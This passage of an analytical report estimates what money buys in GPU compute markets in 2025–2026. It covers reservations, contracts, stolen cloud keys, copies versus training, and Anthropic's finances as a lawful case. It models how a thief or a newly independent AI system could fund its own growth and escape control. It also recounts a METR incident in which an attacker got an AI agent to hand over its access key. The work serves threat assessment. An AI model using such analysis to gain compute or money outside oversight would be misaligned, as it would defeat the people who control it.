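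A customer who needs a fixed number of chips on fixed dates can reserve them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers blocks of up to 64 servers, or 512 GPUs, for up to six months, and the customer pays in full when booking. An example purchase from March 2025 in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* works out at $3.93 an hour for each H100. The same page listed the chip at $5.19 in most US regions in August 2026, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in an update from October 2026, gives $5.97. The price of reserving this ageing chip has therefore risen by half in about a year and a half.

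Contracts of a year or more cost less per hour and make up most of the rental market by value. Customers typically pay a quarter of the total in advance, according to the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research company. Small customers have trouble getting short contracts. The cloud company CoreWeave now asks them to sign for three years instead of one, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

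Buying chips takes longer than renting them. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026) reports that in June the head of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, put the delivery time for 1,000 GPUs at 12 to 15 months. A single H100 card cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that rents out GPUs. The buyer also needs servers, fast networking, a building and electricity.

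| Way to get compute | Price | Minimum term | Paid in advance | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand rental | $4.50 per H100-hour (Nebius, October) | An hour or less | Little or nothing | Minutes if chips are free, otherwise indefinite |
| Short reservation | $5.97 per H100-hour (AWS, October) | Days | Everything | Days to weeks, if a block is free |
| Contract | $2.10–2.70 per H100-hour for a year (April; higher since) | One to five years | About 25%, sometimes more | Often months |
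| Buying chips | $25,000–35,000 per H100 card (July) | None | Depends on the seller | 12–15 months for 1,000 chips |
| Building a data centre | Chips, building and power supply | None | Most of the cost | Four months at the very fastest, usually years |

An actor that wants to grow quickly can end up with fewer chips by signing a long contract, despite the lower hourly price. Suppose it has $1 million. On demand at $4.50 an hour, it could run about 100 H100s for three months. On a three-year contract at $2.35 an hour, the advance payment is about $15,400 per chip, so the money secures only 65 chips, and the actor owes another $3 million over the rest of the term. A company with steady revenue can accept that, but a thief or a newly independent AI system has little proof to offer that it will still be paying in 2029.

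Buying a server ties up money for even longer. In September a seller in China quoted 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server, 40 times the highest monthly rent for one around Shanghai, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. SMM, which publishes market prices, warns that a single quote doesn't establish the market price. At those prices, an actor that reinvests every few weeks would do far better to rent, unless it expected rents to keep rising.

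### The shortage of 2026

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a market where compute was hard to rent at short notice, although chips had been easy to find a year earlier and many investors had expected rents to fall. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU, and customers who had some refused to give it up. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September.

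Posted prices barely reflected the shortage at first. SemiAnalysis's composite price for the H100 stayed near $2.80 from October to March, even as on-demand chips sold out. Providers usually keep their on-demand prices fixed for months, so chips become unavailable before posted prices rise. An actor that used a price list to plan its purchases in February would have found the chips affordable but unavailable.

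Hourly prices caught up later. In October the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published data from Ornn, which tracks GPU rents. Asianet Newsable reports that rents had risen since January by 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, gives 143, 111 and 54 per cent. The Russian figures may mix two comparisons, since Asianet Newsable gives 143 per cent as the most that any chip's rent exceeded the level expected from normal depreciation. Both reports show a steep rise, and the Russian one adds that H100 and B200 rents first fell to about 23 per cent below their January level.

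The newest figures are consistent with this. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25 per cent in July and by another 10 per cent later in the quarter, according to International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). According to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026), the company also reported that rents for its older chips had risen by 30 to 50 per cent in one quarter, and its chief executive said in November that it could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers that day. CNA's *Nebius beats quarterly revenue estimates on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that Nebius customers' advance payments in the third quarter more than covered the cost of building the capacity they had ordered. In the second quarter, advance payments had covered 50 to 60 per cent, according to Zacks Equity Research's *NBIS Q3 Earnings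 Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026).

Almost everyone who publishes these numbers gains from a tight market. CoreWeave and Nebius sell compute, Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and SemiAnalysis sells price data and brokers some rentals. But buyers also describe a tight market. OpenAI's finance chief told the Wall Street Journal that she spends much of her time looking for compute available soon, according to The Decoder. If OpenAI has trouble finding chips at short notice, an unknown buyer with a few million dollars is unlikely to find it easier.

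When rents are rising, a slow cash-out reduces how much compute the money can buy. If rents rise by 30 to 50 per cent while a thief waits three months for a launderer, the same money buys 23 to 33 per cent less compute. Paying for immediate access also reduces the amount. If $3 an hour counts as the list price, an actor that pays $5.97 for an immediate reservation has a b of about 0.5. In the earlier worked example with r at 5, that alone would lower loop gain from 1.33 to 1.0 and stop the growth, before any mark-up that sellers charge a buyer who needs secrecy.

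### What a frontier training run would take

Epoch AI has estimated that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but in a large training run it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, it completes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. The run would therefore need

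5 × 10²⁶ / (1.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 350 million GPU-hours

which cost about $1 billion at $3 an hour. To finish in three months, the developer needs some 160,000 H100s working together. Developers rarely publish such figures, and newer models may well have taken more, in which case the cost and the number of chips rise in proportion.

The same GPU-hours cost more at October's prices, about $1.6 billion at Nebius's on-demand rate for the H100 and $2.1 billion at AWS's reservation rate. Even the nearly $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit would not have been enough, since a thief who keeps 40 to 65 per cent of such a sum ends up with $600 million to $975 million after about half a year.

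Even with more money, a buyer could not get enough chips, because no spot market sells 160,000 connected chips for three months. One AWS block of 512 H100s would take 78 years to do the same work. According to AWS's documentation for its Chinese regions, a customer can hold 256 servers across several blocks, which would shorten this to about 20 years if the blocks could work as one machine.

Sellers offer clusters of about that size on long contracts. SemiAnalysis describes deals for 50 to 100 megawatts of capacity, or about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and sometimes more. A GB300 does about two and a half times as many operations per second as an H100, so in three months 48,000 of them would supply three-quarters of the compute for a training run the size of Grok 4's. But AI companies sign these deals for four or five years and often help design the cluster. Even a one-year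 contract for 160,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour would commit the customer to about $3.3 billion, with over $800 million due in advance.

### Why the chips have to be connected

In conventional training, the slowest link can hold up the whole cluster, because every update to the weights needs results from all the chips. Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, and every update requires each server to send one full set of numbers. This takes 4 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, a normal speed inside an AI cluster, and 27 minutes over a 1-gigabit-per-second internet connection. For 100,000 updates, the transfers would take less than five days on the fast links and about five years on the slow ones. Real systems divide and compress the traffic, and some methods let distant machines exchange results less often, but the difference in speed explains why developers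 pay for clusters.

Sacra's *Lambda customer at Iambic Therapeutics on GPU infrastructure choices* describes the same divide at Iambic, a drug discovery company. For training, the company reserves identical GPUs with fast links between them and schedules the work in advance, which costs $500,000 to $1 million a month. For running finished models, where demand comes in bursts, it mostly uses AWS.

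Copies can run without fast links between servers, though each copy of a large model may need all the chips in one server. An actor that only wants more copies can therefore rent spare capacity from many providers, including small marketplaces. IntuitionLabs found H100s on one such marketplace, Vast.ai, for $1.49 an hour, a quarter of AWS's price. Old chips are useful too. The V100, which is almost ten years old, can still run some medium-sized language models, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*.

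### What $10 million and $100 million rent

| | $10 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours at $3 | 3.3 million | 33 million |
| Share of Grok 4's estimated training compute | About 1% | About 10% |
| H100s for three months at $3 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| H100s for three months at $5.97 | 760 | 7,600 |
| H100s for one year at $2.35 | 490 | 4,900 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that chips are available to rent. The thief in the opening example, who kept $6 million of a $10 million theft, could pay for about 460 H100s for three months at AWS's October price, which fits within a single block. So the short-notice market can supply what a theft of this size can buy, as long as a block is free and AWS accepts the customer.

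With $100 million, the actor starts to run into the market's limits. At $5.97 per chip-hour, the money buys about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Algorithms have improved since then, so a competent team could build a considerably better model with the same compute. But it would need 7,600 connected chips, 15 times the largest AWS block, and would have to negotiate with a provider that could instead rent them to an established customer on a longer contract. Running copies on scattered chips is still easier at this scale, but an actor searching dozens of providers for 7,600 chips will probably pay more for the last thousand than for the first.

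### The fastest known build

An actor that can't rent a frontier-scale cluster might try to build one. The fastest known build is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI says it built a system of 100,000 H100s there in 122 days in 2024, then doubled it in another 92 days. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said a 100,000-GPU system would normally take three years to plan and another year to get working.

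xAI already had much in place when the 122 days began. It moved into an empty factory, so it did not have to construct a building. Nvidia was ready to supply the chips, and investors had just put $6 billion into the company. The local grid could not deliver enough power at first, so xAI brought in mobile gas turbines, which led to a long dispute over air pollution and permits. At the card prices of July 2026, 100,000 H100s would cost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, excluding servers, cables and cooling. If 1,000 chips now take a year or more to arrive, a newcomer would wait at least three times as long for the hardware as xAI took to build the site.

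Experienced builders can add capacity quickly because they prepare years ahead. CoreWeave (2026) reports that it brought more than 200 megawatts into use in the third quarter of 2026. By SemiAnalysis's conversion, that is enough power for roughly 96,000 GB300s, more than a Grok 4-sized training run would need to finish in three months. But CoreWeave had secured 4.6 gigawatts of power, of which 1.7 were in use, and it has about $47 billion of debt. Its customers have signed up for $132.5 billion of future services, so a new buyer would have to compete with them for the new chips.

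### Stealing compute

Someone who steals compute doesn't have to cash out first or answer a seller's questions. A thief can take over someone's cloud account and start servers at the owner's expense. It is often simpler to steal an access key, a secret string of characters that a model developer gives each customer. Anyone who has the key can send requests to the developer's models, and the developer bills that customer. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves who used stolen cloud logins to run language models, and estimated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

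METR (2026) published an unusually detailed account of such a theft from its own systems. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server, with a control page written largely by AI. A flaw in the page silently disabled its login and left the page open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching lists of new websites for names related to AI. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its access key, and the agent gave it.

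Over three weeks the attacker used model access that would have cost about $600,000. METR's staff missed this because their own tests regularly use enormous amounts of model access and produce strange error messages. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill, and it could not set a spending limit on the key. Once staff realised the extra usage was not from a test, they traced it to the server, shut the server down and replaced the keys. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

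To pay for $600,000 of compute with stolen cryptocurrency, a thief who keeps 60 to 85 per cent after cash-out and pays 50 per cent above list price would have to steal between $1.1 million and $1.5 million. The METR attacker got that much compute without a launderer, but could use it in fewer ways. The key gave access to finished public models, which can write code or search for flaws, but no control over chips, so the attacker could not have used it to train a model from scratch. The access was also bound to end once somebody looked at the usage figures.

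Most victims would probably look sooner, because they pay for what thieves use. KPMG recommends immediate alerts for unusual spending and cites a developer who was billed $82,000 after someone stole a key to Google's Gemini models. To maintain a large supply, a thief would have to find new victims at least as fast as the old ones cancelled their keys.

According to US prosecutors, Charles Parks took more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud companies between January and August 2021. He opened accounts under various names, persuaded the companies to give him larger allowances and postpone payment, and opened new accounts when they suspended the old ones. He used the compute to mine cryptocurrency worth just under $1 million. He made a profit only because he never paid for the compute, since at full price he would have earned back less than 30 cents per dollar (an r below 0.3).

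Access to the strongest models may now be a target in itself. In May 2026 METR received a warning about a group of hackers who seemed to be after money and may have been looking for such access. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. METR took nearly all its public services offline while it investigated. It found no sign that the group had reached any private data.

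## Running more copies or training a better model

Compute closes the loop only if it raises what the actor earns in later cycles. Idle chips don't do this, and neither do chips that train a model nobody will pay for. Extra compute has five main uses. The delays in the table are rough estimates for an actor whose chips are already running.

| Use | Delay before it can affect income | What it changes |
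|---|---|---|
| More copies | Minutes to hours | The number of tasks the actor can attempt |
| Longer reasoning | Minutes to hours | The chance of success on each task |
| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | Days to weeks | Skill at a particular kind of task |
| Research experiments | Weeks to months, if they work | The efficiency of later training and running |
| A new large training run | Several months to a year | General ability, and possibly new skills |

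### One budget, two uses

At $3 an hour, $10 million buys 3.3 million GPU-hours, which would run 48 eight-chip servers for a year. In a training run, the same GPU-hours would supply about 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

How many copies the servers can run depends mainly on memory. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the 671 billion weights of its R1 model in January 2025. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. Compressing them to half a byte each lowers the model's quality somewhat, but they then fit and leave about 300 gigabytes free.

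All the copies on a server share one set of weights, but each needs its own working memory for the text it has read and written so far. R1 needs about 7 gigabytes per 100,000 text fragments, and many other models need more. One server can therefore handle about 40 long tasks at once, or about 400 tasks a tenth as long, though each copy slows down as the server fills up.

So the 48 servers could keep about 1,900 copies working on long tasks all year, at about 60 cents per copy per hour. The lawful earner in the earlier example needs an r of about 1.4 and so would have to make a little over 80 cents an hour from each copy.

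If the actor used its compute to train a model instead, it would have about as much as DeepSeek used for V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3's training in 2024, not counting earlier experiments. Training methods have improved since then, so the same compute should now produce a better model. But the actor can already download V3, R1 and their successors for free, so training a new model is worth the money only if it earns more than they do.

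### What more copies add

Copies are the safest purchase because they start work at once and the actor can buy any number it can afford. They also run on servers spread across different hosts, so if one host closes an account, the copies on the others keep running. As long as there are enough separate tasks, twice as many copies will do about twice as much work.

Copies of a model all have the same skill, so they compete for the same opportunities. At the price of GPT-5's search for new flaws in smart contracts, $10 million would pay for about 8 million examinations, or nearly 2,900 for each contract it searched. The first pass barely covered its costs. Later passes might find some flaws that it missed, but they could not plausibly earn back the $10 million.

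Putting more copies on a single large task also brings diminishing gains. *Agensh* (2026) describes a system that organises AI agents into teams to rebuild existing software. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, one agent passed 34 per cent of the tests after six hours. A team of 128 passed 51 per cent and a team of 1,024 passed 55 per cent, so eight times as many agents added only four percentage points.

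The larger teams did save time. The team of 128 passed 30 per cent of the tests within half an hour, while a single agent had not done so after two hours. For a thief trying to exploit a flaw before someone else does, speed may matter more than the extra points.

Part of the problem is coordination. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) tried a single large team on four tasks, and on all four it did worse with 100 agents than with 64. Running ten separate teams of ten and keeping only the best result beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent. Picking the best result requires a reliable way to score the attempts. A hacker rehearsing a theft has one, but a logo designer mostly doesn't.

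Small teams can avoid the losses. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) tested a system that keeps programming agents from making conflicting changes to the same files. As the maximum team size rose from two to eight, the total cost grew from $199 to $429, but each percentage point of the score still cost $5 to $6. Eight agents are far fewer than 1,900 copies, so this is weak evidence about what a large budget would achieve.

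### Longer reasoning

An actor can instead give each copy more inference compute (the compute used to run a model) per task, for example by letting it write out more reasoning before it answers. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* reports that using 100 times as much inference compute often raises a model's score on a benchmark from about 20 to about 80 per cent, although some models' scores level off sooner.

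Longer reasoning can make an agent succeed more often but earn much less per dollar spent. Suppose a job pays $200 and an agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time when it spends $1 per attempt. It earns $40 per attempt on average, so r is 40. If it spends $100 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, it earns $160 on average and r falls to 1.6, but its profit per job rises from $39 to $60. An actor with plenty of jobs should therefore make many cheap attempts, while one that has run short of jobs should reason longer about each. Longer reasoning is also worthwhile for valuable tasks that the agent can't do cheaply.

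Each model also has a point beyond which more compute hardly helps. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a chart from METR to estimate what it costs for AI agents to do an hour's worth of a human software engineer's work. Grok 4 cost $0.40 per hour of human work at its most cost-effective task length and $13 where its performance began to level off. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, which is about what the engineers cost. Ord warns that the chart may overstate the costs of OpenAI's models several times over. These prices are out of date because newer models can do much longer tasks, but every model on the chart eventually levelled off.

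According to Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), extra reasoning helps most when answers can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming. Thefts from smart contracts are therefore a good fit for extra reasoning.

Longer reasoning can also partly replace training. Ord cites estimates suggesting that ten times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes roughly a thousandfold increase in inference compute, but performance often levels off before that.

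A model trained with the $10 million budget would need about 1,000 times its usual compute on every task to match one trained by the same methods with 100 times as much training compute. The servers that could run 1,900 copies would then do only as much work as about two copies of the better model. That might be acceptable for planning one very large theft, but it would make a freelance business unprofitable. The actor pays for training once but for longer reasoning on every task, so training a better model makes more sense the more tasks the actor expects to do.

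### What fine-tuning can do cheaply

Fine-tuning can improve a skill for very little money. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 problems with worked solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $21 at $3 per GPU-hour. The model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 27 to 57 per cent, partly because the researchers also made it reason for longer. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1, which is much better at mathematics and programming, cost about $294,000. Either sum is a small part of a $10 million budget.

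Both results depended on work that somebody else had paid for, or that DeepSeek had paid for earlier. The open model in *s1* had already learned a lot of mathematics, and a stronger model from Google had written the worked solutions. Training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one is called distillation. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), heavily distilled models seem more brittle than one would expect from their benchmark scores, so a higher score may not bring in much more money.

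The actor also needs a model it can change. If its advantage comes from a closed model it rents, it may have to start again from a weaker open one. Some developers sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but they can see what the customer is training the model to do.

An actor with no stronger model to imitate could use its own copies to produce training data. The copies spend a lot of compute on each task. The actor keeps the successful attempts, trains the model to reach similar results with less compute, and repeats the process with the improved model. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing 29 million games against itself. Ord recounts that after 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and that it levelled off after 40 days. By then it played at a professional level even without searching through possible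 moves.

Ord thinks it is unclear whether the method would take language models as far, and noted in October 2025 that no AI company had visibly succeeded with it. A Go program can also play unlimited practice games, each with a definite winner. A hacking agent gets a similarly clear result from a simulated theft, but it would soon run out of new flaws to find. It could practise on past thefts, though it might learn little about the flaws that remain.

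Gains from reinforcement learning, the general name for training on attempted tasks, also come to require much more compute. Ord estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the same improvement as 100 times as much inference compute. Early gains seemed to need little compute because AI companies started from a very small amount. Epoch AI thinks that the 10,000-fold figure rests on limited data and that training methods have probably improved since. A small actor would probably do best with a skill that the large developers have neglected, because early gains that need little compute may still be available there.

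### Experiments and a new model

A new model is the most direct way around a saturated market, because it could earn more per copy or do work that the old one could not. Most of the compute for developing a model is used before the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training that no released product used directly. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an openly documented model, are similar. If the $10 million were split the same way, the final run would get about 5 × 10²³ operations, or 0.1 per cent of the estimate for Grok 4.

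An actor that follows a published recipe can skip many of the experiments but ends up with roughly what everyone else can build. It also needs people or AI systems that can run the project. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. An actor that obeys the law must also pay for data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books, more than the estimated compute cost of Grok 4.

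Better algorithms make small runs more useful every year, though possibly by less than the 3 to 10 times a year estimated for recent progress. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that pre-training improved 2.5 times a year for the largest runs and 1.5 times a year for small ones.

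These differences matter a great deal to an actor with $10 million, a hundredth of the Grok 4 estimate. If chip prices stayed constant, a tenfold improvement each year would let that actor train an equally capable model two years after Grok 4. With a threefold improvement it would take about four years, and with a 1.5-fold improvement more than eleven. In each case, much better models would probably be free to download by then.

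The actor could run its own experiments to try to beat the general trend. Some gains are limited, however. If a piece of software already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, for example, further work can at most double its speed. As more AI researchers work in parallel, they also tend to duplicate one another's work, which Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect". A small actor might still find something valuable, but it would be competing with companies that spend far more on the same search.

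A training project has to make up for the income the chips would otherwise have earned. If the actor uses 10 per cent of its yearly compute to improve its model and has the result after six months, the copies must earn 20 per cent more in the second half of the year for the project to break even within the year. If the project has a one in two chance of working, they must earn 40 per cent more when it does for it to break even on average. By these figures, a fine-tuning run that uses a few per cent of the year's compute is often worth trying, but a new general model that uses all of it is not.

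Saturation makes training more attractive. If the last tenth of the copies have no work, the actor loses no income by using their chips for training. A rational actor with a narrow skill would therefore probably run more copies first, then fine-tune as each additional copy earned less. It would attempt a new large model only once it had much more money.

### How many copies the training hardware can run

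A developer that has just trained a frontier model already has the chips to run many copies of it or to train a better one. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed the first option in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, whoever trains the first human-level AI could immediately use the same chips to run an enormous number of copies.

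Karnofsky assumed that such a model would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The training compute would then keep one copy running for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

or 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the number of people who worked for Google. Because each copy could do the work of a highly paid professional, he argued, the copies could earn money and rent more hardware, which might soon increase their number to billions.

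For Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Karnofsky's method gives about 160,000 copies for a year. His own estimate was much larger because he assumed 2,000 times as much training compute. His assumption about the compute needed to run each copy looks reasonable for current models. A server with eight H100s running at full speed would support 80 of his copies, within the range of 40 to 400 for R1.

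The number of copies running at any one moment can be higher, because a training run lasts less than a year. Finishing a run of Grok 4's size in three months would take 160,000 H100s, which would fill 20,000 servers and could run between 800,000 and 8 million copies of a model like R1. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, likewise expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful future model could run millions of copies, based on the cluster sizes projected for about 2027.

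So the argument holds for the owner of a frontier cluster, though with millions of copies instead of hundreds of millions. It applies much less to an actor that steals or downloads the weights, because that actor still needs chips to run them. With $10 million, it can run only about 1,900 copies on long tasks. Karnofsky's further step, from many copies to much more money, also requires enough profitable work for all of them.

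Longer reasoning reduces the number of copies further. Ord points out that if a model reaches human level only by using 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can do only 1 per cent as many tasks at once, so the millions of copies become tens of thousands. If most of the improvement had kept coming from pre-training, the first human-level systems might have cost much less than human workers from the start, and their owner could have put the profits into more copies. But each tenfold increase in inference compute may raise the cost of using the model by up to ten times. Ord therefore thinks there may be a period when human-level systems cost more than the people they could replace, and running more of them would lose money.

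People disagree about how much recent progress has depended on such spending. The Alignment Forum post *distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* argues that newer models often cost more per task because they take on larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person. It suggests that most of the gains of 2025 probably did not come from spending more on compute relative to the cost of human labour.

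High initial costs may also fall quickly. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million text fragments to score 27 per cent on a difficult mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. If costs fell tenfold each year, a task that cost $50,000 when an AI system first managed it would cost $500 two years later.

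Under that trend, high running costs would delay the loop by a year or two. The delay would hurt a small actor more than a large developer, because rivals who can run the same or a similar model would see their costs fall too.

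## AI companies as a lawful example of the loop

The leading AI developers run the loop openly. They sell access to models that are skilled at programming and office work, spend the revenue and their investors' money on compute, and use the compute to serve customers and train stronger models. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its starting capability was programming. In the first quarter of 2025, when it released its programming tool Claude Code, its revenue was $376 million. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue had grown thirtyfold to $11.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*.

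### How fast the revenue grew

Fast-growing companies often report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic scales up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company has verified the data behind the $81 billion figure.

Anthropic's own figures for 2025 and April 2026 come from Banker's *Anthropic достигна оценка от 183 млрд. долара след ново финансиране* (2025) and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. The May figure is from Fortune (2026), and Reuters attributed the July figure to one unnamed source.

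| Date | Run rate | Who gave the figure | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about $1 billion | Anthropic | – |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion | Anthropic | about 3 months |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Anthropic | about 5 months |
| April 2026 | over $30 billion | Anthropic | about 2 months |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | Press report | 2 to 3 months |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | One unnamed source | about 4 months |
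| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | Anthropic | about 9 months |

OpenAI was much larger in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion, but it spent $34 billion. These figures come from audited accounts that reached the press, as summarised in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, and those payments alone exceeded OpenAI's revenue. Estimates of OpenAI's run rate in autumn 2026 range from about $50 billion (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*) to nearly $70 billion (Axios, citing unnamed sources). The two companies are also hard to compare because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, including the cloud companies' cut. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warns that this inflates Anthropic's revenue relative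 to companies that count only what they receive.

### How much of the revenue goes back into compute

Anthropic's spending on compute fell from about $2.50 for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. The table's figures for 2025 come from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, those for the first half of 2026 from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and those for the third quarter from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

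| Period | Revenue | Compute | Operating result | Rough loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | Loss of over $8 billion | Zero |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion | 0.5 |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion | 1.17 |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion | 0.94 |

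The last column is the revenue left after all other costs, divided by Anthropic's spending on compute. In 2025 the other costs exceeded revenue, so nothing was left for compute. The figures are rough because the costs include non-cash items. Without one of these, a $2 billion charge linked to matching donations, the third-quarter figure would be about 1.14.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives enough detail to fill in the loop-gain formula for the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, so r was about 6.8. About half of the revenue was left for compute after wages, partners' fees and other costs (k = 0.51). Serving customers took at most 27 per cent of the compute bill (u = 0.27). These are the prices Anthropic paid, so b is 1 and G is about 0.9.

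Anthropic therefore earned far more per dollar of working compute than the thief in the earlier example needed, and lost about the same share of its income before it could buy more compute. Its loop gain was close to one mainly because it used about two-thirds of its compute for training, research and internal work. If it could have sold all its compute at the same rate, its loop gain would have been about 3.5, but with no compute left for training, it would soon have lost its customers to rivals with better models.

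### Ordering chips before the revenue exists

Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Much of what it used in the second quarter of 2026 would therefore date from contracts it signed between late 2024 and mid-2025. Its annualized revenue run rate then was between $1 billion and $3 billion, going by the press reports in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI*. Even if it had promised suppliers all of that revenue, it could have ordered at most $750 million of compute a quarter, well below the $5.6 billion it used in the second quarter of 2026.

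How long an AI company waits for computing power depends on what the supplier still has to build. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to rent up to a million of Google's AI chips, and Associated Press' *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025) reported that well over a gigawatt of capacity would come online in 2026. Google and other suppliers will deliver another $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity between 2028 and 2031. Chips that are already running are available much sooner. Anthropic signed a series of deals for SpaceX's Nvidia chips between May and October 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, and expects to have the full capacity in December, when it will cost about $3.1 billion a month.

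By November Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute, with $70.7 billion due within a year. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year and other costs still took about a third of it, Anthropic would have $54 billion towards the $70.7 billion. It can't simply cancel the orders if growth disappoints. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80 per cent of an earlier, smaller total was either non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Amodei has said that if revenue grows fivefold in a year when he had planned for tenfold, "then you go bankrupt".

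### What outside money adds

The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion. It had therefore used only about $9.4 billion of outside money, though it had spent $16.3 billion on compute since the start of 2025. In the first half of 2026 its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. So investors covered roughly $13 billion of spending up to the end of 2025, and since then the loop has more or less funded itself.

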